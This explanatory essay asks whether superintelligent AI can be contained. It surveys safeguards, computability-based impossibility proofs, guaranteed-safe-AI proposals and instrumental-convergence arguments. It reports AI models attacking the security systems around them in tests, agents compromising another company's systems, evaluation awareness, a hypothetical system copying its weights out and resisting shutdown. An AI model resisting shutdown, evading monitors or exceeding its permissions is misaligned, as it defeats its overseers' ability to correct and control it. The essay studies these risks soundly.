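# Can superintelligent AI be reliably contained by known safeguards?

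## What the claim says, and three ways to read it

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work, including mathematics, engineering, planning and persuasion. Nobody has built one. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, have long asked whether people could control one. Many of them say nobody has shown that any known safeguard is strong enough to do so, and by late 2026 people at the leading AI companies were saying the same. This claim can mean at least three different things, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

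A safeguard is any measure for preventing an AI system from causing serious harm. Developers build some safeguards into a model, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, and put others around it, such as a second program that monitors its behavior.

Containment has a narrow sense and a wide one. In the narrow sense, it means cutting a system off from the outside world, for instance by running it on computers with no internet connection. In the wide sense, it means keeping a system's effects within bounds that people have set, by any method. A model that answers millions of customers a day is not contained in the narrow sense, but it is contained in the wide sense if it never acts outside its permissions. The debate over superintelligence is mostly about the wide sense, because total isolation would defeat the purpose of building the system. Even a system with no internet connection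 has to give people answers to be useful, and it can affect the world through what they do with those answers.

Alignment means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend; misalignment is the failure to do so. A system can have aims in this sense without having feelings or consciousness. A chess program has one because its moves tend towards checkmate whatever the opponent does. A well-aligned system would stay within its bounds even if nothing confined it, and perfect containment would hold even a badly aligned one. Much of the argument is about how far alignment and containment can each make up for faults in the other.

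### From Good's machine to the systems of 2026

The British mathematician I. J. Good stated the problem in a 1965 essay on the ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is circular, because people who rely on the machine for those instructions must already know that it is docile, and they need an independent way to find that out.

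AI systems now do part of what Good described. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company put the share for February below 1%. The work Claude "leads" includes work that people still supervise, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

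Better evidence came in November from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. It also warned that the acceleration might extend only to well-specified tasks, and found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because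 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

On 10 November Anthropic went further. In a filing for its stock-market listing, it said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes this determination, which Anthropic based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Such judgements may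 get harder to make, because research-relevant abilities are improving fast and becoming more difficult to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The other dated marker concerns computer security. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026). Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal. This is expert work, but computer security is only one of the many fields in the definition of superintelligence, so Astra's record can show only how safeguards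 perform against a very capable specialist.

### Six kinds of safeguard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided control methods into two kinds. Capability control limits what a system can do. Developers might confine the system, give it incentives to cooperate, keep it deliberately weak, or set tripwires that shut it down at signs of danger. Motivation selection determines what the system aims to do. Developers might specify its goals or rules directly, give it only modest goals, give it a procedure for working out what people would want, or start with a system whose aims are already acceptable and make it more intelligent. Bostrom considered capability control a temporary aid at best. The safeguards now in use include both kinds, and it helps to sort them by what they do.

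Isolation keeps a system away from things it could damage. Developers train and test models in a sandbox, a closed software environment with little or no network access. In the summer of 2026, after agents in a cyber evaluation compromised another company's systems, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen protections including isolation and network controls. Isolation makes a model less useful, because every tool or account a developer gives it is also a possible way out.

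Monitoring means watching the system while it runs. OpenAI uses classifiers, programs trained to sort activity into categories, to check Astra's reasoning and actions and to stop whatever looks unauthorised. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews activity without delaying it, from interventions that block an action before it takes effect. Only blocking helps when the harm is irreversible. All monitoring depends on monitorability, the extent to which people or other systems can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. A superintelligent system would also do work that its overseers could not do themselves. Scalable oversight refers to methods that weaker overseers, human or machine, use to judge the work of a more capable system.

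Alignment training shapes a model's aims by rewarding the behaviour developers want and penalising the rest. The gains can be large. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised or manipulative requests for forbidden cyber assistance in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and a zero in testing will hold in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its behaviour differ, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

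Inspection means examining a model's inner workings rather than its words. At each step a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers search them for patterns that correspond to concepts or plans. OpenAI already runs classifiers on activations to detect cyber abuse. But to settle the containment question, inspection would have to identify the aims of an unfamiliar system, which is much harder than recognizing a known kind of request.

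Access limits restrict who may use a model. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, and it later limited a model called GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Vetting customers does not stop a model from acting against an approved customer's wishes.

The remaining kind protects the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who obtains a copy can run it without the developer's monitors and train away its refusals. A system that copied its own weights to outside computers would leave behind every safeguard its developer had placed around it. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make theft harder. The company had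 also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it considers that scale representative of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry.

Developers stack these measures so that harm requires several of them to fail at once. How much this helps depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose each of three layers misses one harmful attempt in ten. One attempt in a thousand gets through all three if the misses are unrelated, but one in ten does if the same weakness defeats every layer. A system good at finding weaknesses pushes the rate towards one in ten. OpenAI concedes a related point, writing that its monitors "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase". Bostrom held a similar view in 2014.

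### Three pathways to catastrophe

A catastrophic pathway is a sequence of events by which an AI system could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Most of the literature is about three of these pathways, and each challenges different safeguards.

In the loss-of-control pathway, training gives the system a harmful aim that its developers did not intend. The system behaves acceptably while they can still correct it, and gains access or resources until they no longer can. This can happen without a malicious user, so OpenAI treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate danger from misuse. It applies safeguards against such action to its internal work as well as its products. Limiting who can use the system does almost nothing to prevent this kind of harm, so protection depends mainly on isolation, monitoring, inspection and alignment.

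In misuse for a biological or cyber attack, by contrast, a person supplies the aim and the system supplies skills the person lacks. Better obedience increases this risk, because a model that does exactly what its user intends is dangerous when the user intends mass murder. The relevant safeguards are refusals, access limits and the security of the model's weights. These safeguards have to hold against every user who tries to get round them, including users who share methods that work.

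In the third pathway, AI research advances faster than people can understand it. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, with human involvement shrinking or absent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated this on 30 November 2026 but thought models could become capable of it in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The danger is that if each model helps to train and check the next, an unnoticed fault can pass from one to another while people understand less of each version. Anthropic has written that rare cases of misalignment could compound in this way, "growing more frequent but less understood", as quoted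 by The Decoder. This pathway also contributes to the other two and leaves less time to repair any safeguard that fails.

### Three readings of the claim

The present-day claim is that nobody has shown any safeguard available now to be adequate for a superintelligent system. A safeguard might work without anyone having shown that it would, so the claim could be true even if the first superintelligence turns out to be harmless. Refuting the claim would require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case would have to cover superintelligence and survive hostile review. Good results with current models are not enough unless there is a reason to expect them to carry over to far stronger ones. Failures carry over more easily, since a barrier that a weaker system has defeated is unlikely to stop a stronger one. The exception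 is a failure caused by carelessness, such as a badly configured sandbox, which is better evidence about the operators than about the method.

In its assessment of its 2026 models, Anthropic argues that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed anyway. So even for models well short of superintelligence, the argument relies more on the models being aligned than on the safeguards.

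The tractability claim is a forecast that few approaches are likely to become adequate in the time available. It depends on how fast safety methods improve and how much time there is. Evidence for it would include methods that become less reliable as the gap between overseer and system widens, or signs that capabilities will keep accelerating. METR saw no convincing evidence of significant bottlenecks to Anthropic's progress within the next 12 months, though it said it might be missing some. Evidence against the claim would include a method whose error rate stays low as the gap widens, or signs that AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else. Of the three readings, this is the only one whose truth policy can change without a technical discovery. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing, which means slowing capability progress without stopping it so that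 safety work can keep up. Pacing would directly increase the time available.

The impossibility claim is that no safeguard could ever be adequate. If it is true, the present-day and tractability claims follow, but neither of them implies it. Decades of failed attempts would support it only weakly, because it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. A single adequate method would refute it, even one too slow or expensive for any company to use. The claim also depends on what "adequate" means. If it means zero risk, the claim is also true of bridges and aircraft and has little to do with AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that risk never reaches zero but rejects the impossibility claim. He writes that the right choices can make the risk very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Amodei runs a company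 that sells AI, and he states this belief without demonstrating that it holds for superintelligence.

Public statements often blur these readings. An open letter of October 2025, whose signatories included five Nobel laureates, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably", along with strong public support. That condition makes sense only if it might one day be met, so the letter fits the present-day claim but is hard to reconcile with the impossibility claim. Establishing impossibility would require an argument of principle. The best-known candidate, from computability theory, is that no general test can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will cause harm.

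## Proofs that no general test for harmful programs can exist

The computability argument begins with ordinary computer programs. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether any general method could tell if a program will ever finish, a question now called the halting problem. The answer is obvious for some programs, such as one that counts down from ten and stops, or one that prints the same word again and again. Many others are hard to classify. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would stop, because nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that no such number exists. Running the program may not help, because a program that has run for a thousand years might still stop tomorrow.

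Turing proved that no method of predicting whether a program will stop works for every program. Suppose a program called Halt takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether that program stops on that input. Programs are text, so one program can serve as the input to another, or to itself. We could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop on its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is no, it stops at once. Now consider what happens when Contrary runs on its own text. If Halt answers that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops, and if Halt answers that it will loop, Contrary stops. Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no program can answer every case correctly in a finite time.

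### From stopping to harming

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use Turing's result to argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. To contain it, people would need a function Harm(R,D) that returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. A second function, Control(R,D), would let R run only if Harm(R,D) returned FALSE.

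The proof takes any program T and any input I and builds a new program, HaltHarm(T,I), with two instructions:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm humans.

The first instruction has no effect outside the computer, so it cannot hurt anyone. The computer reaches the second only if the first finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I. If Harm existed, anyone could safely use it to check HaltHarm(T,I). TRUE would mean that T stops, and FALSE would mean that it runs forever. If T were the search described above, for example, the answer would settle Goldbach's conjecture. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

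This theorem is sound, but it is about all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, the paper also assumes that R can simulate any program, that D can contain any program and input, and that R's language includes an instruction that harms humans. In effect, the machine will run any program it receives from the world, including HaltHarm. The ability to simulate any program would not be enough by itself, because if the machine had no way to carry out a harmful instruction, the correct answer to Harm would always be FALSE.

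The paper's result also depends heavily on its definition of containment. A machine counts as containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". The checker must therefore catch every harmful action and never block a harmless one. An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), called containment impossible, whereas the published paper refers to "total containment". The published paper also acknowledges that approximate checkers could bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero.

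### Rice's theorem and recognising a superintelligence

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the general form of this result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It states that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's description. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which can be decided by counting them.

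Alfonseca and colleagues draw a second conclusion from Rice's theorem. Some programs would display superintelligence and others would not, so no general procedure can decide which ones do. They infer that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

That inference is weaker than it sounds. Rice's theorem rules out a test that could read any program's code and always give the right verdict. People usually judge ability by setting problems and marking the answers instead. It is decidable whether a system can solve each of 1,000 given problems within an hour, because someone can run it and check. Such an exam may miss abilities it does not cover, but that would be true even if Rice's theorem were false.

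### A checker that may refuse

Undecidability means that every harm-checker fails on some programs, either by answering wrongly or by never answering. It does not determine which kind of mistake the checker makes, so a checker can avoid ever passing a harmful program by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe.

Suppose a program is harmful if it opens a valve that floods a workshop. For simplicity, the programs take no input and cannot write new code. Checker A passes a program only if the instruction to open the valve appears nowhere in its text. Checker B also passes those programs, but it simulates the rest for up to a million steps and passes any that finish without opening the valve.

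| Program | Harmful? | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints "hello" and stops | No | Passes | Passes |
| Opens the valve | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Opens the valve if 2 + 2 = 5 | No | Refuses | Passes |
| Counts to a billion, then opens the valve if 2 + 2 = 5 | No | Refuses | Refuses |
| Looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the valve on finding one | Unknown | Refuses | Refuses |

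Neither checker will accept a harmful program. Of the three programs that are certainly harmless, Checker A rejects two and Checker B rejects one. Raising the limit to ten billion steps would allow the fourth program to be accepted. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the fifth program would run forever, so no limit would be high enough, and the checker would need a proof of the conjecture to accept it. Better checkers can accept more programs, but none can accept every harmless program and reject every harmful one.

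Checker A also rejects useful programs. If the workshop sometimes needs water, Checker A rejects every program that could supply it. A checker that rejects everything is perfectly safe but useless. A superintelligence's usefulness under such a checker would depend on how much of the work people want from it could be proved safe, which cannot be determined from computability theory. The theorem therefore rules out one kind of safeguard, a checker that is never wrong about any program in either direction, but does not establish the impossibility claim.

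### Particular programs, and programs built for checking

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge objected soon after the 2021 paper appeared. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) distinguishes arbitrary programs from particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" then finishes is easy to predict. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers regularly reason about what their own programs will do, and they have formally verified an operating system, proving mathematically that its code meets its specification.

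Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not work under such restrictions. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary subroutines, and that even a system better than people at every task they routinely face would not need to run them.

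CSER is right about the logic, since people can still write simple programs in a flexible programming language. But its analogy shows only that some particular statements have proofs, and others, such as Goldbach's conjecture, remain unproven. CSER's design rule would also make some AI agents less useful, because they are useful partly because they write and run their own code. CSER itself warns that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice.

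The 2021 paper uses the example of the busy beaver, the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify it at every size. According to the paper, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. But a known six-state program writes more than 10^18,267 symbols before it stops. So people can solve individual cases of a problem that has no general solution, but a tiny increase in program size can make the next case far too hard to solve.

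In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues suggest changing the systems instead of looking for a better checker. They point out that a standard neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, performs a fixed amount of calculation for each input and therefore always finishes. If its input is L bits long and people have a program that marks any output as acceptable or unacceptable, they could run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and judge every result. The problem is therefore decidable, but there are far too many inputs to check in practice. With 300 bits, enough for about 38 characters of text, there are roughly 2 × 10^90 inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

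Their less demanding method is to run the judge while the system is in use and return a harmless dummy answer whenever the judge rejects an output. This works for any model that always finishes, but it too makes the system less useful, because some answers will be dummies. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge function.

An AI agent runs a model in a loop, using each result to decide what to do next, and the loop may never end even though every pass through the model does. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. This restores decidability but, as they acknowledge, doesn't make the system safe. A judge that looks at outputs one at a time can approve a series of steps that look harmless but do damage together. They also propose building systems from components with proven properties. This works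 for halting, because a finite chain of steps that all finish must finish too. Proving harmlessness this way is more difficult, since two harmless components can be dangerous in combination.

Gumbau Mezquita, a computer scientist, replies in a preprint that limiting systems to finite, halting ones makes only individual cases decidable. He uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. People might therefore verify one fixed machine, but no general procedure can certify a safety property across all finite machines. He concludes that no checker can be at once sound (never passing an unsafe system), complete (never refusing a safe one) and fast enough to use. The examples above fit this, since Checker A is incomplete and trying all 2^L inputs is too slow.

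His second result is about systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can determine, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. This matters for recursive self-improvement, where people would like one certificate to cover a whole line of successors. However, developers could still check each version before it runs and refuse any change that nobody can prove safe. They would lose time and some good upgrades, and they would be under pressure to skip the check whenever a competitor did.

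### Which impossibility arguments are theorems

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a wider case for impossibility. He points out that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable even in principle. He accepts that people can fully verify and control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, but he focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He requires complete safety for such a system because he thinks partial safety means nothing when human survival is at stake.

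Yampolskiy and Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, gave a short version of the argument in the magazine *Nautilus*. They argue that to control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. They maintain that people can do none of this reliably.

Unexplainability is mostly an observation about current AI systems, whose workings researchers understand poorly, and better methods could change it. Unpredictability depends on an informal argument that anyone able to foresee a superintelligence's choices would have to be equally intelligent. That is plausible for predicting exact choices but not for predicting limits on them. A beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's next move, but knows that the grandmaster's bishop will stay on squares of one colour. The beginner knows this from the rules of chess, and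 nobody has a complete set of rules for the real world. Only unverifiability rests on a theorem, which rules out a general verification method but not a proof about a particular system.

The demand for complete safety is a judgement about acceptable risk, and Hunt and Yampolskiy disagree about what follows from it. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Hunt reports that Yampolskiy told him safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which Yampolskiy considered better than nothing. Hunt thinks the chance is vastly smaller. He also put the problem to Jan Leike, then a head of AI safety at OpenAI, who answered that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world", only good enough and not good enough.

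Hunt's best point is that a superintelligence would find and exploit even a tiny flaw. This weakens the concession by Alfonseca and colleagues about very small error rates. A checker that wrongly passes one harmful plan in a billion is reassuring when plans arrive at random, but much less so when the system making the plans can search for one that gets through. A checker that passes only plans it can prove safe handles this better, provided its assumptions about the world are correct.

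Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* combines five constraints into a single argument against complete control, defined as predicting everything an AI system does and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. The support for these constraints varies greatly.

| Constraint | Main support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable | A theorem, applied to AI commands by analogy |
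| Indeterminacy | Hume's argument that facts alone do not yield moral conclusions, and the view that no code can capture morality | Disputed philosophy |
| Incorrigibility | Arguments that capable agents may resist correction, with simplified mathematical models and a simulation | An argument about agents, supported by particular models |
| Unverifiability | Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness | A theorem, with a narrower reach than containment |
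| Incomputability | The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues | A theorem about arbitrary programs |

The incompleteness argument is the weakest. Haider compares Gödel's unprovable statements to the order "Disobey this order", which nobody can consistently obey. Such an order shows that an AI system cannot obey every possible command. But containment does not require a system to obey every command, and ignoring this one would do no harm.

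Löb's theorem poses a more serious difficulty. Haider imagines a machine that acts only when it can prove the results will be good, and that has to design a more powerful successor. If the successor uses the same logic, the machine cannot in general prove that everything the successor proves is true, so it cannot simply trust the successor's reasoning. It might still prove something narrower, such as that the successor's code contains no instruction to open the valve. Haider draws a modest practical conclusion, that people should give up on perfect control and put their resources into managing risk, with formal verification as one imperfect tool.

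### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to use proof constructively goes by the name guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the programme, and the group included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They compare current AI to early civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later helped to reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade. They want AI systems to come with similar quantitative guarantees, which need three parts:

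- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what its builders are unsure about.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification would include rules against collisions. The verifier would have to show that the car obeys those rules in every situation the model covers. While the car is in use, a monitor would check that the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a simpler backup system if they do not.

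The verifier can be a program of a few hundred lines, even when the proofs it checks are extremely hard to find. People could therefore let a powerful AI system search for proofs without trusting or understanding it, as long as they trusted the verifier. This partly answers Gumbau Mezquita, who argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI system must itself be a general AI system and therefore need its own supervisor. A small verifier could remove the need for further supervisors, although people would still have to trust the specification and the world model.

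Those two parts are much harder. A specification that forbids harm must define it, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the word has disputed edge cases. Builders can substitute something measurable, but a measure that tracks harm in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises against it. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would also require a detailed model of what people do with advice.

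Critics of the programme can therefore object that the physical world is too complicated to model well enough. One of three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a 1,000-step plan, that guarantee is only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but about 99.9% if ε is one in a million. It is hard to see how anyone could justify an error bound that small for a social or biological setting, particularly when a capable planner may favour plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

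They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be operating in a world that accurate models can describe. That is reasonable, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can inspect. They recognise this problem for human behaviour, where they doubt that a model can be both accurate and understandable, and suggest covering a range of possible behaviour instead. A wider range makes the guarantee safer, but it also makes the verifier reject more plans, as Checker A did.

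Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, which also lets outsiders challenge them, but the assumptions may still be false.

Later work by Melo and colleagues and by Gumbau Mezquita changes the theory more than the practice. Melo and colleagues propose that provably safe systems should also be guaranteed to halt, but they report no experiments and have only planned to apply their method to language models. Gumbau Mezquita's 2026 result implies that a system that keeps changing itself would need a new proof after each change.

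Narrower guarantees look more achievable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computer chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These devices need only simple specifications and could limit damage even if nobody could verify the AI system using them. However, a synthesiser whose specification lists only known pathogens would not stop a system that could design a new one.

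## Arguments from the goals and abilities of capable agents

Computability theory leaves open what any particular superintelligence would do. Another line of argument starts from what such a system would try to achieve and how good it would be at achieving it. The best-known statement is MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has studied the subject for two decades. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares made the same case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument has five premises:

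1. A superintelligence will pursue goals, and will go on pursuing them when something gets in the way.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, keeps the same goal and controls more resources.
3. Developers cannot choose a system's goals precisely with present methods, so its goals will differ from the ones they intended.
4. A superintelligence will outmatch the people and programs that oversee it.
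5. The first serious failure may be final, so people will not be able to learn from it and try again.

MIRI concludes that human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Its leaders put the chance above 90% if governments do not intervene soon. They also expect that safe designs exist in principle, so they are making a very strong form of the tractability claim, not the impossibility claim.

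### Whether a superintelligence must pursue goals

MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean persistently changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome. Its example is Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which finds another plan whenever an opponent blocks one. MIRI argues that any system able to complete long projects in an unpredictable world must work in much the same way, because it has to notice obstacles and keep finding ways round them. Companies are also deliberately training for this ability, since customers will pay for it.

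This argument is good for systems that carry out long projects but weaker for systems that only answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes building the second kind instead, in the form of a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. People could use it to speed up ordinary science, estimate whether an action proposed by another AI system would cause harm, or help design more capable systems safely.

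The designers would have to keep the system from acquiring goals. If training rewarded the system whenever its predictions came true, it could score well by making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose a training objective that doesn't depend on anything the system does in the world. They also suggest restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. A system that answers on that assumption has no incentive to manipulate the reader.

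The main difficulty is that people could turn such a system into an agent. Anyone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to make a company rich, carry out the answer and report the result. That loop would be an agent even if the program inside it had no goals. A Scientist AI could therefore reduce the danger only where its operators chose not to build the loop, and it would not restrain a competitor who built an agent directly.

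### Why most goals favour staying on

Nick Bostrom gave the second premise its usual name, instrumental convergence, in 2012. The idea is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Stuart Russell summed it up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has long rejected the fear behind this argument. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that AI systems, which did not evolve, will lack them unless someone builds them in. LeCun is right that intelligence does not bring a survival instinct with it, but a machine could resist being switched off without one. Russell's coffee-fetching robot does so only because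 it could not deliver the coffee if it were off.

LeCun's second reply is that designers can write limits into the objective itself. He favours machines that plan by minimising an objective that includes safety terms the machine cannot change. If engineers could write those terms correctly, a robot would not knock people over to reach the coffee. However, the design of present language models has no place for such terms, and writing them raises the same problem as writing the safety specifications in guaranteed safe AI.

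Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). To illustrate the proof, suppose a machine can either switch itself off for good or go through a door and settle in room A or room B. There are six ways to rank these three endings from best to worst. Being off ranks first in two of them and one of the rooms ranks first in the other four, so going through the door is the better choice for twice as many rankings. With 99 rooms behind the door, it is better for 99% of rankings. Turner and colleagues proved that, in a large class of simple mathematical worlds, an action that keeps more options open is best for at least as many rearrangements of the agent's values as one that keeps fewer. They define power as the average ability to achieve goals from a given position, and they also show that moving to the more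 powerful position is not always best.

The theorem covers agents that choose perfectly. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result to many imperfect agents, provided that changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect their behaviour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking in trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Turner himself has since argued that training often fails to produce systems that optimize their reward, because a reward reinforces certain behaviour without becoming the system's goal.

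The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that much follows even if a superintelligence has goals picked at random. He separates two claims that Bostrom conflated: that resources might be useful to a system, and that the system would try to acquire them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't think it would be worth the effort. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by first acquiring a data centre.

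Gallow asks which choices a perfectly rational agent with random desires would make more often than if it chose at random. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources as such, and concludes that the case for expecting catastrophe by default is weak.

Some of the biases Gallow does find are worrying. Other people are a large source of uncertainty in any plan. For this reason, *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that a superintelligence would prefer plans in which other agents make few of the decisions. Gallow also has no natural way to say which decisions a superintelligence would typically face. A system that runs a company for years would face many more situations in which money and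 freedom of action matter than one on an hour-long errand to buy milk.

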